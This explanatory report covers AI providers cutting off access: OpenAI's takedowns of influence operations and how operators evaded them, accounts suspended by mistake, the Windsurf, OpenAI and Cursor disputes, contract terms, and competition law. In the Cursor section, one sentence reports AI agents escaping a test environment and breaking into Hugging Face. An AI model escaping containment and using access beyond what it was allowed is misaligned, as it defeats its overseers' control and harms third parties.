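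OpenAI counted about 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos from the operation, and 63,300 views on the most popular of 56 TikTok videos. It saw no evidence that anyone had shared the YouTube videos more widely or that the media had cited them. Even so, the operation was still running a year after a provider had publicly exposed it and cut it off, and it had adopted a new format.

The operator of A2Z apparently moved from OpenAI to a competitor. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation that had used its Claude models, and OpenAI linked it to the same actor. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published a detailed report. Without that report, OpenAI would have seen the operation stop posting, resume on a smaller scale and never return to OpenAI's models.

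An operation's social media accounts sometimes stay active even if nobody returns to the provider. OpenAI closed a small network of ChatGPT accounts, apparently Chinese, that criticised the Philippine president and Hong Kong's democracy movement. The Philippine news site Philstar.com later found that some of the operation's accounts on X were still running. In June 2026 OpenAI noticed that an X account in a new Chinese operation was sharing the same kind of material about the president, but did not consider this enough to link the two operations.

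Banned operators can return easily, partly because they can hide where they are. The Chinese groups in the June 2026 report and the Russians behind the Burke Institute all reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which make a connection seem to come from another country. The Chinese operators also planned for the loss of their social media accounts. One of their internal reports, which they had asked ChatGPT to polish, recommended keeping backup accounts and separating their activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

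### Operators with more than one model

Many operators are already using several companies' models when a provider detects them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes actors apparently from China who had used, or tried to use, models from both OpenAI and another American laboratory. The No Bell user asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini. When a provider closes their accounts, these operators may simply switch to a tool they already have.

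An operation can also run a model on its own computers, where no provider can withdraw it. The person with links to Chinese law enforcement described such an arrangement in status reports that they asked ChatGPT to edit. The reports covered "cyber special operations", the person's term for a large programme of harassment and propaganda against critics of the Chinese government. According to one report, teams in the person's province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI could not confirm this.

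In mid-October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the politician who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead anyway and broadly followed the original plan. The refusal delayed the operators by two weeks at most.

The campaign achieved little. OpenAI found accounts using the campaign's hashtag, but most of their posts had no reactions, and the most popular image on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. The user said that social networks took down almost 200 of the campaign's profiles in the first few days. These removals therefore seem to have hurt the campaign more than the loss of ChatGPT's advice did.

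In this case OpenAI learned from the user's repeated visits that the campaign had started, which hashtag to search for and how the wider programme worked. If it had closed the account after the first request, it would have stopped the editing but might never have seen the later reports. OpenAI has not said when it discovered the account, so there is no sign that it left the account open on purpose. But a provider investigating an operation has to choose each time between closing the account and continuing to see what the operators do.

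The two Chinese propaganda groups in the June 2026 report used VPNs to reach American models, which suggests that open models were not a full substitute. They used the American models to attack American AI policy. OpenAI could not say why they chose its models. They may have wanted better English, or found ChatGPT more convenient than setting up a model themselves. Either way, closing their accounts took away a tool they preferred, although neither group seems to have found an audience, and OpenAI put their activity in Category 1.

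### What the threat reports leave out

These findings come almost entirely from OpenAI, which closed the accounts and chooses which cases to publish. It describes its October 2024 report as a sample of its cases. It also has a commercial and political interest in the subject. It presents its work as part of "democratic AI", and its June 2026 report concerns campaigns against American data centres and, probably, OpenAI itself. This doesn't make the cases false, and many include screenshots of posts that outsiders can look for. But OpenAI doesn't publish the accounts' full records, so readers can't check how it decided who was behind them.

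The selection also affects what the cases show about reach. OpenAI finds operations partly because other companies have already noticed them, or because the operators carelessly left matching text online. A careful group that rewrites everything the model produces would be harder to catch, and no provider would see a group that runs an open model on its own computers. Category 2 may therefore be typical only of the operations that get caught.

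Even for the operations it catches, a provider seldom knows what happened afterwards. It can detect a return only if the operators use its models again and it recognises them. Most of these operations also had tiny audiences before the closure, so small audiences afterwards don't show whether the closure had any effect. A better test would compare how much each operation posted in the weeks before and after its accounts closed, then compare the change with that of similar operations that kept their access. Social networks hold much of the data for this, but providers would need to tell them which posts came from which accounts. The A2Z case comes closest to such a test in OpenAI's reports, but it has no comparison group.

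On this evidence, closing accounts interrupted one operation that depended heavily on AI and mostly inconvenienced the rest. The information that providers gathered and shared may have been more useful than the closures. Meta banned the Facebook pages in the No Bell case, and removing pages takes away an audience, which closing a ChatGPT account cannot do. But Meta had supplied the lead, so it might have banned the pages without OpenAI's help.

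### Accounts closed by mistake

Enforcement also affects people who have done nothing wrong. On 5 June 2026 some OpenAI users lost access to their accounts. OpenAI wrote on its status page that an issue, which it did not specify, had caused accounts to be "incorrectly suspended". It restored access and then had to fix the users' subscriptions and credits.

Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a log from an outage-tracking service, shows the incident lasting almost 17 hours, from 13:26 UTC to 06:16 the next morning. OpenAI marked the problem as resolved at 16:09 on the first day, then reopened it. A log with the same title from Pulsetic (2026), a similar service, stops at that first resolution and so gives a duration of under three hours. It adds that the affected users received an email about their accounts. The incident also disrupted Codex, OpenAI's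 coding tool.

The notices don't give the number of people who lost access or the cause. An abuse check may have misfired, or the fault may have been unrelated to enforcement. Three weeks later, another OpenAI error affected paid subscriptions. Pulsetic's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) lists it as lasting about ten hours. Nothing connects it to the earlier suspensions.

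An error that closes one account is much harder to spot than one that affects many people, who all complain on the same day. The user may not know what triggered the closure, and the provider may assume that the complaint comes from a genuine offender. Scammers also falsely claim to have been banned unfairly. According to OpenAI, when WhatsApp banned one scam network's groups, the operators told their victims that a competitor had falsely reported them.

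The risk of closing innocent accounts grows if a provider relies more on automatic detection. A check that wrongly flags one innocent account in 10,000 would flag 10,000 out of 100 million, probably far more than the number of accounts that belong to influence operations. Human investigators can catch many of these errors, and OpenAI says its investigations still need a great deal of human judgment, but it has not published how often it closes an account in error.

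A stricter check would catch more propagandists, but also more innocent users. A propagandist can replace a closed account using a new email address and a VPN, while an innocent user who wants their subscription, credits and saved work back has to wait for the provider to restore the account.

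## What happened when providers cut off competitors?

Providers have also cut off large companies that were open about who they were. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's access to its models. Windsurf is a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. The next month Anthropic cut off OpenAI. In August 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop supplying Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought, but it dropped the plan in December.

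Windsurf and Cursor are editors for writing software with help from an AI model, and their users can choose among models from several companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make some of these models, also sell their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, so they both supply Windsurf and Cursor and compete with them.

### Windsurf loses Claude

OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf in April 2025, according to Tech.az, and press reports put the price at $3 billion. Anthropic launched its Claude 4 models soon afterwards. Cursor, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, had direct access from the start, but Windsurf did not, so its users had to supply their own API keys.

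Windsurf then lost most of its supply of the older models too. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced this on X on 3 June (Blumberg 2025, *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models*). He wrote that Anthropic had given "less than five days of notice" and that Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity (*Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models*, Briefly's extract from a TechCrunch report).

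Windsurf rationed the Claude 3.x models because too little capacity was available elsewhere, removing them from its free plan and from trials of its paid plan except for users who brought their own API keys. Paying subscribers kept the models but were warned about possible shortages. Windsurf also cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter and recommended it as a strong alternative. In the same statement, which Cognition now publishes, Windsurf said that Anthropic's conduct would harm many others in the industry.

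Some Windsurf customers had already left. Ronald Mannak, a start-up founder who had used it since late 2024, had switched to Cursor because he could use Claude 4 more easily there, according to The American Bazaar.

Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan explained the decision at a conference that week. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* reports that he confirmed the main reason was the news that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. Anthropic wanted to concentrate on "lasting partnerships". Kaplan also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and was adding more through Amazon.

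OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's executives and key staff, and the rest of the company merged with Cognition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. On 16 July, six weeks after Mohan's post, Windsurf announced that all its paying users had first-party access to Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models it had previously been unable to buy directly. Free users still had to supply their own API keys.

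### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own API access less than two weeks later. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes a report in the magazine WIRED that this happened on a Tuesday, which would be 29 July 2025. The news came out on 1 August. WIRED's sources said Anthropic had told OpenAI why it was losing access, but did not mention any advance notice.

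Anthropic spokesman Christopher Nulty said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in direct violation of Anthropic's terms of service. The terms bar customers from using Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" and from reverse engineering the service (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

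OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models, according to The Decoder's summary of the WIRED report. The tests included coding, creative writing and responses to sensitive subjects such as self-harm and defamation. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, replied that AI companies routinely evaluate each other's systems to measure progress and improve safety. She called Anthropic's decision disappointing but said OpenAI respected it, and noted that OpenAI had not cut off Anthropic in return.

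Nulty had complained about staff using Claude Code, and Wong had defended the comparisons. A programmer who writes part of GPT-5's software with Claude Code is using a rival's product to build a competing one, while a researcher who gives both models the same coding problem and compares the answers is doing what Wong described. OpenAI may have done both, but neither company has published records showing how much of each took place.

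Anthropic said it would still allow API access for benchmarking (measuring models on standard tests) and for safety evaluations. Crouse understood this to include OpenAI, while The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify. The exception is hard to police. A laboratory that runs coding problems through Claude learns how its own model compares, which is benchmarking, but it also learns which skills to improve before launch. Anthropic can see the problems and Claude's answers, but it can't see what the laboratory does with the results.

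OpenAI has not regained ordinary access, as far as is publicly known. In January 2026, Anthropic also banned developers at Elon Musk's xAI from using Claude, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

### Cursor gets notice, then a new agreement

Cursor's position changed in April 2026, when Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, obtained the right to buy it for $60 billion later in the year or to pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work. SpaceX had recently merged with xAI, which makes the Grok models. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) describes the deal as part of SpaceX's effort to catch up with rivals in AI coding tools.

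In July SpaceX's AI business released Grok 4.5, which the company said it had trained "alongside Cursor", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The phrase is vague, but it suggests that Cursor, an OpenAI customer, was helping to train a competing model before SpaceX owned Cursor.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end its contract with Cursor and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says this was the maximum notice the contract provided. The contract also gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. The proposed date was 76 days after the notice and exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, so a 90-day limit may have determined it, but the contract is not public. Cursor would keep the OpenAI models it already had until the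 shutoff, but would not receive new ones.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, citing the conduct of two Musk companies that belong to SpaceX. It said that Twitter, now called X, had breached its contract after Musk bought it. It also said that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, and noted that xAI's own terms of service were similar to those it had broken. OpenAI was also concerned about Astra, a more capable model it was about to release. According to Engadget, OpenAI had recently slowed Astra's development over cybersecurity concerns, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

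Musk replied that he "couldn't care less", according to Shah and Kalia's Reuters report, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor and now a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory. He wrote that the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter and had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express.

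Truell also said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. He had an interest in making the loss look small, and nobody outside the company has checked the figure. It is a share of traffic, so it does not support Engadget's report that only 5% of customers would notice. If every user sent one request in twenty to an OpenAI model, the share would be 5% but every user would be affected.

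Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would increase the computing capacity for Claude models in Cursor. This reduced the damage to Cursor because its users would still have Claude.

OpenAI published a help page for developers who wanted to keep using its models inside Cursor. They could use their own API key, connect through a cloud platform, or install an extension that runs Codex inside the editor. The first two options would work only for chat and agent tasks on the developer's own computer, not for autocomplete, automatic model selection, cloud agents or scheduled automations.

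OpenAI extended Cursor's access past the planned cutoff of 12 November without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a French report. On 30 November SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build. On 2 December OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement, which gave Grok Build the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement also strengthens protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

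*OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as crediting "important technical progress" by the two teams. OpenAI did not say what the progress was. Clubic points out that nobody outside the companies can tell what would prevent another dispute over the terms.

The table compares the three cases.

| | Windsurf | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
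| Provider | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Date of cut-off | Early June 2025 | 29 July 2025 | Proposed for 12 November 2026; never took effect |
| Notice | Less than five days | None reported | 76 days, then an extension |
| Provider's reason | OpenAI's reported purchase; limited computing capacity | Breach of the ban on building competing products | Past breaches by Musk's companies; accountability for Astra |
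| Customer's answer | It had wanted to pay for full capacity | Testing rivals' models is standard practice | OpenAI's models were about 5% of traffic; talks were under way |
| Access that remained | Users' own keys; other companies running the models | Benchmarking and safety evaluation, though perhaps not for OpenAI | Existing models until the shutoff date |
| Outcome | Direct access to Claude Sonnet 4 for paying users by 16 July 2025, under a new owner | No publicly known return of ordinary access | New agreement on 2 December 2026, under the same owner |

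### Rivalry or worry about misuse?

Providers may have made these decisions to avoid helping a competitor, or because they feared that the customer would misuse the model's outputs, above all by training a rival model on them. A provider that wanted to avoid helping a competitor would care most about who owns the customer, and would have little reason to restore access while that owner remained a competitor. A provider that feared misuse would try to close every route through which the outputs could reach the rival, and might restore access in return for reliable safeguards.

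Rivalry explains the Windsurf case better than concern about Claude's outputs does. Kaplan gave OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf as the main reason, and paying users regained direct access soon after a different company took over. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might also have wanted to keep data generated by Claude away from OpenAI. But Anthropic acted before OpenAI owned Windsurf, and programmers could still use Claude there with their own keys. If Anthropic had been mainly worried about outputs, it would probably have tried to close that route too, or at least asked for safeguards before cutting off a paying customer.

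Anthropic was probably short of computing capacity, but that does not explain why Windsurf had no direct access to Claude 4 when Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin all did. The reported sale of Windsurf gave Anthropic a reason to put it last when rationing capacity.

Rivalry and misuse are hard to separate as motives for cutting off OpenAI, because competing is itself a form of misuse under Anthropic's terms. OpenAI could break the clause on competing products without training on Claude's answers, and the published accusation concerns the use of coding tools, not distillation. Rivalry alone does not explain the timing well, since Anthropic had sold OpenAI access when the two were already competitors. The approaching launch of GPT-5 may have made Anthropic less tolerant. The exception for benchmarking and safety evaluation suggests that Anthropic did not object to every use by a rival, although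 it is unclear how much access OpenAI kept.

The evidence of past misuse is strongest in the Cursor case because Musk had admitted the distillation under oath. OpenAI withheld future models, including Astra, but left the existing ones available, which makes sense if it was more worried about misuse of the more capable model. The new agreement is also consistent with a concern about misuse, since Cursor still had the same owner but the restrictions on outputs had changed.

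OpenAI's help page is harder to reconcile with a fear of distillation, because a developer who used a personal key would still receive OpenAI's answers inside an editor that SpaceX controlled. The arrangement might still have reduced the risk, since OpenAI would deal with many separate customers under its ordinary terms. Whether SpaceX could have collected the answers depends on how the editor handles them. If OpenAI thought SpaceX could collect them, allowing personal keys left a large gap in its protection against distillation.

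OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act. The market research firm IDC said in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turned model access into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex, which was one of the three alternatives that OpenAI offered developers. But Codex had already competed with Cursor before the sale, while OpenAI was still supplying Cursor. The sale changed the situation by giving Cursor an owner with competing models and a record of breaking OpenAI's terms.

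Anthropic also competes with xAI and had reason to fear distillation, but it kept supplying Cursor. It had banned xAI's developers in January, yet in August it promised more capacity for Claude in Cursor, which xAI's parent company, SpaceX, now owned. In the meantime it had begun renting computing capacity from SpaceX, for $1.25 billion a month according to a TechCrunch report cited by Clubic. Depending on SpaceX for computing power gave Anthropic a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic may also have thought the risk of distillation was lower than OpenAI did, since Musk's admission concerned OpenAI's models. Its choice shows that this risk did not oblige a provider to cut Cursor off.

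OpenAI may have had similar incentives by December. TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public, and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing capacity. Clubic stresses that neither idea is confirmed. The stronger protections may have resolved OpenAI's original concern, or they may have given it a respectable justification for a deal it wanted for other reasons. Publishing the protections would help outsiders judge which explanation is more likely.

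### Why the application makers regained access

Windsurf and Cursor both ended up with access to their suppliers' newer models. Windsurf regained access when OpenAI's attempt to buy it failed and Cognition, already an Anthropic customer, took it over. Cursor kept the owner that OpenAI had objected to and negotiated new terms with OpenAI instead.

In both cases the provider was willing to supply a product that competed with its own coding tool. Windsurf still competed with Claude Code after Cognition bought it, and Grok Build still competes with Codex. An application maker seems more likely to lose access by being sold to a company that makes rival models than by competing with the provider's coding tool. The programmers who use the application have no say in such a sale and may learn of it from the news.

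A provider also loses paying users when it cuts off an application maker. Windsurf said that it had always been willing to pay, and Cursor had been a customer of OpenAI for nearly four years. Anthropic gave up much less by refusing OpenAI, which used Claude partly to measure and possibly to build its own models. Anthropic therefore had less reason to resume negotiations.

The length of notice largely determined whether users lost anything before the dispute was settled. Windsurf had days to find new capacity, and its free users lost access unless they brought their own keys. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days and then an extension, so Cursor's users never lost the existing models, though for three months they didn't know whether they would. Contracts and competition law affect how much notice a customer can demand, but OpenAI's extension went beyond the maximum in its own contract, so the extension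 was voluntary.

The contract's cancellation window may also explain why OpenAI gave notice so quickly. If it had waited to see whether it could agree new terms with SpaceX, it might have lost the right to cancel, whereas it could still negotiate after giving notice. This is an inference from the dates and from OpenAI's description of the contract, but it would explain how OpenAI could have firmly refused in August, made a wider agreement in December, and been sincere both times.

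Two recoveries are too few to show that application makers usually regain access after being cut off. Both companies attracted wealthy buyers, and SpaceX was large enough for OpenAI to consider a custom contract worthwhile. A small firm might not be able to offer a provider new technical safeguards, much less a useful supply of computing capacity. Disputes that involve Musk, OpenAI or a $60 billion purchase are also more likely to be reported than a start-up that loses access to its model and closes.

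## What notice and legal protection does a cut-off customer have?

Cursor got far more notice than Windsurf, under a contract it had negotiated with OpenAI. Most customers accept the provider's standard terms without negotiating when they open an account, and what they can demand after a cut-off depends mainly on those terms.

### What the standard terms promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026, Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end an agreement, either without a reason or for a breach. The customer can keep the agreement by fixing the breach within the 30 days. Anthropic can end an agreement immediately only if it reasonably believes the law forbids it to serve the customer.

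Anthropic's separate power to suspend access removes much of this protection. It may suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking its rules on use, supported countries or competing products. It must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer in writing, but it need not do so before the suspension. A customer accused of a breach may therefore be without the model for the whole 30 days it has to fix the problem. A breach by one user of the customer's product is enough, so a single traveller who misuses the travel firm's booking assistant could in theory cause every other traveller to lose the service.

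Anthropic may also suspend a customer for reasons that aren't the customer's fault, such as a material rise in the cost of providing the service. It sells the service "as available" and doesn't promise uninterrupted service. In Windsurf's case, Anthropic cut capacity and left the account open. Windsurf's contract is not public, but a customer in the same position on the current standard terms could probably not use the 30-day rule to get its capacity back.

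OpenAI's *Services Agreement* took effect on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post on the company's developer forum. The agreement does not let OpenAI terminate without cause in the middle of a term, but either side can decline to renew by giving 30 days' notice. The order form or purchase page sets the length of the term, and a short term offers little protection. OpenAI may suspend a customer for violating the agreement or its policies, or to deal with a "Security Emergency", which includes any use that could reasonably create a security risk, a credible risk of harm or legal liability. It must try to keep an emergency suspension narrow and to restore access promptly once the customer has solved the problem.

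Under its earlier *Business Terms*, OpenAI could suspend a customer for breaking its policies only after "repeated or material violations". The 2025 agreement dropped this threshold. OpenAI issued a newer version dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes from it the same clauses on refunds and indirect damages as in the 2025 agreement, and its machine-written summary lists three grounds for suspension that closely match the 2025 ones.

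Bans on competition vary more between providers. Anthropic's ban on competing products, which it invoked against OpenAI, could, if read literally, cover a coding tool that competes with Claude Code. OpenAI forbids only using its models' answers to develop competing AI models, and it exempts some classifiers that the customer keeps to itself. Cursor therefore did not break OpenAI's standard rule merely by competing with Codex. Google's rule resembles OpenAI's. Developers who accept Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* must also accept its general API terms, and in a 2025 version Google barred them from developing models that compete with its services.

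The table compares Anthropic's terms with OpenAI's standard agreement and with the version that OpenAI offers to US government buyers.

| | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI standard, May 2025 | OpenAI for US government, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | Suspected rule-breaking by the customer or a user; risk to the service; legal bar; higher costs; a supplier's cut-off | Violation of the agreement or policies; security emergency; legal requirement; overdue fees | Security emergency; legal requirement |
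| Ending the agreement without cause | 30 days' notice | Not during a term; 30 days' notice of non-renewal | Not during a term |
| Ending it for breach | 30 days to fix the breach | 30 days to fix the breach | Through the government's disputes procedure |
| Ban on competing | Products, services and models | Models | Models |
| Refunds | None promised in the main terms | None, with narrow exceptions | Unused fees, if OpenAI discontinues a service |
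| Limit on liability | 12 months' fees; nothing for a suspension | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | As in the standard agreement, with further exceptions such as fraud |

### What a broken promise costs the provider

Suppose the travel firm pays a provider $2,000 a month and loses $200,000 in profit when its assistant stops working. Under either company's standard terms, it could recover at most $24,000, and normally nothing for lost profits. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute, probably a cut-off customer's largest direct expense, and accepts no liability for any suspension. A provider that ended an agreement without the promised notice would therefore risk little money.

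An OpenAI customer may owe money after losing access. If the customer has promised to spend a minimum amount, the unpaid part is due immediately when the agreement ends, unless the customer ended it because of OpenAI's breach. So a firm that OpenAI removes for breaking its rules could have to pay for months of service it can't use.

California law governs both companies' agreements with most customers outside Europe. The state's Civil Code doesn't let a company exempt itself from responsibility for fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that the rule also applies to clauses that cap damages. But the court left companies free to limit what they owe for an ordinary breach of contract, which is what most complaints about a cut-off would allege.

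Disputes are also slow. Anthropic's customers must try to settle informally for 45 days, and OpenAI's for 60, before they can begin arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. A customer given 30 days' notice would therefore lose access before arbitration could begin. Anthropic lets either side ask a court for an order before then, which might restore access. OpenAI's exception covers orders to stop abuse of its services or infringement of intellectual property, so it is far more useful to OpenAI than to a customer. Arbitration is usually private, so other customers may never hear of a claim that a customer wins or settles.

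### Contracts that large customers negotiate

A change-of-control clause lets one side end a contract when someone buys the other. OpenAI relied on such a clause to give notice to Cursor, and says it typically uses custom contracts with large partners.

The two standard agreements deal instead with assignment, the transfer of a contract to another company. Anthropic's customers need its consent to transfer their agreements. OpenAI's agreement lets either side transfer it, with 30 days' notice, to a company that takes over substantially all of that side's business. Neither rule necessarily applies when a buyer acquires a customer's shares, because the customer usually remains the same legal entity and the contract isn't transferred. Anthropic can end the agreement on 30 days' notice anyway, so it hardly needs a separate clause for share purchases. If a Chinese company bought the customer,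 Anthropic could probably suspend the customer's access at once under its ownership rule of September 2025.

A large customer can also bargain for a longer commitment. The software company ServiceNow signed a three-year deal with OpenAI in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026). The companies did not disclose the deal's terms, but the Wall Street Journal reported that ServiceNow had committed to a level of revenue. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, a signed order form overrides the general terms, and later changes to those terms mostly don't affect it. A customer could use the form to secure a notice period or access to a named model, if OpenAI agreed.

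The General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, approved a government version of OpenAI's terms in April 2026. Under this version, OpenAI may not suspend an agency for a policy violation alone, and must continue the service while the two sides resolve a dispute. It also needs the agency's consent before it materially reduces the service. These concessions follow largely from procurement law, so a private company can't expect to get them by asking, but they show that OpenAI can operate under such terms.

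### When refusing a rival breaks US competition law

American law leaves companies largely free to choose their customers, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). The main exception is Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals. A refusal to supply can occasionally count as shutting them out.

The most helpful precedent for a cut-off customer is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and would not sell that rival its lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company because it had ended a profitable arrangement without a convincing business reason, which suggested that it was giving up income to weaken a competitor. But in *Verizon v. Trinko*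 (2004), the Court placed that case "at or near the outer boundary" of liability, and courts have been reluctant to go further.

Windsurf resembled the rival in Aspen in that it had been a customer and was willing to pay. But it would first have had to show that Anthropic held monopoly power in some market, and its own recommendation of Gemini suggested that good substitutes existed. Anthropic could also have cited its shortage of computing capacity as a business reason. Cursor would have had similar trouble because it had played down its reliance on OpenAI's models. A customer would have a better case if no product could compete without the provider's model, and if the model stayed that far ahead long enough for a court to call the provider a monopoly.

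The closest American ruling on API access concerns Facebook, which let outside apps connect to its network unless they competed with it. In 2013 it cut off Vine, Twitter's video app. The Federal Trade Commission sued years later, and in 2021 Judge James Boasberg held that a general policy of refusing rivals was lawful. He accepted that withdrawing access from particular apps might have been illegal, but said this had happened too long ago to justify the order the commission wanted. On this reasoning, a customer that loses existing access has a somewhat better claim than one that never had any, if someone sues quickly.

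The law is much stricter when competitors agree with each other to refuse a customer. Providers that share warnings about an abusive account are safer if each decides for itself whether to close it.

### What EU law adds

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to change cloud suppliers. A supplier may demand no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and must normally help with the move for up to 30 days while keeping the service running. These rights apply when the customer decides to leave, so they don't oblige a supplier to keep serving a customer. Whether a model API is a "data processing service" under the Act is also unsettled. The definition covers on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources. That fits the servers a model runs on, but a customer who buys only the model's answers has little control over those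 servers.

Another part of the Act may be more useful, because it makes an unfair term that one business imposes on another non-binding. The Act presumes a term is unfair if it lets the supplier end the contract at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds. The assessment considers how easily the customer could switch. This protection covers terms about data access and use, and related remedies. A customer could argue that prompts and answers are data, and the provider could reply that it sells a service, but neither reading is settled.

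The EU's 2019 regulation on platforms and business users comes closest to a general duty of notice. A platform must explain why it is suspending a business and must normally give 30 days' notice before ending its whole service to that business, except in cases such as repeated violations or a legal obligation to act sooner. But the regulation only covers platforms that connect businesses with consumers, such as app stores and marketplaces. A model that answers questions inside a travel firm's own app doesn't do that, although a shop for third-party apps inside a chatbot might. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation.

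EU competition law gives a rival seeking access somewhat more protection than American law does. Under the *Bronner* judgment (1998), a dominant company usually has to supply a rival only if the rival can't do without the product. In *Android Auto* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice relaxed this condition for platforms that a company has developed for others to use. A model API is arguably such a platform. The customer would still have to prove dominance, and the provider could defend a refusal on security grounds. But authorities can act before a case ends, as Italy's competition authority did in December 2025 when it ordered Meta to suspend terms that excluded rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp's interface for businesses.

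Some national laws give customers more protection. In France, a company that abruptly ends an established commercial relationship can owe damages if its written notice was too short for the length of that relationship. A French customer might rely on this rule even where the contract provides for less notice. However, OpenAI and Anthropic apply Irish law to their European customers, and it is uncertain whether the French rule would override that choice.

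### Should notice be compulsory?

When a provider suspects abuse, giving notice allows the customer time to do more harm. A propagandist could use 30 days to prepare new accounts, and a laboratory distilling the model could use them to collect as many answers as possible. MiniMax moved much of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day, so a warned customer could probably collect a great many answers in a month. A sensible duty of notice would therefore exempt suspected abuse, as the 2019 regulation does in part.

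The difficulty is that the provider decides what counts as abuse. An exemption from the notice requirement for any breach of the terms would have let Anthropic cut off OpenAI without notice. A narrower exemption could cover only a risk of serious harm or the copying of a model, and could require the provider to state its reason in writing. OpenAI accepted similar terms for government agencies. It kept the power to act immediately in an emergency but gave up immediate suspension for lesser violations.

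A provider can also give notice while restricting some access, as OpenAI did when it withheld new models from Cursor. If providers had to give a month's notice of cut-offs with a commercial motive, such as a change of ownership or a shortage of capacity, they would lose some revenue and flexibility, but the requirement seems unlikely to make anyone less safe.

It would not help customers whose accounts a provider closes by mistake, like the OpenAI users suspended in June 2026, because the provider believes it is dealing with abuse. They need a quick appeal to a person who can restore the account, and neither standard agreement sets a deadline for such an appeal.

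## What happened when a model was withdrawn from every customer at once?

Notice periods give customers little protection when a government steps in. Anthropic's terms allow it to cut off access immediately for legal reasons, and on 12 June 2026 a US order barred it from serving an unknown share of its customers. That evening, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, three days after releasing them. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

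### The release on 9 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic judges the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It therefore gave Mythos 5 only to selected members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets organisations use such models to fix flaws in their own systems before attackers find them. Fable 5 went on general sale. AWS (2026) sold it through Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS, and GitHub (2026) added it to Copilot, its coding assistant.

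According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told officials about the release several times and that they did not object. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said that the government had also helped to test Fable 5 and approved its deployment.

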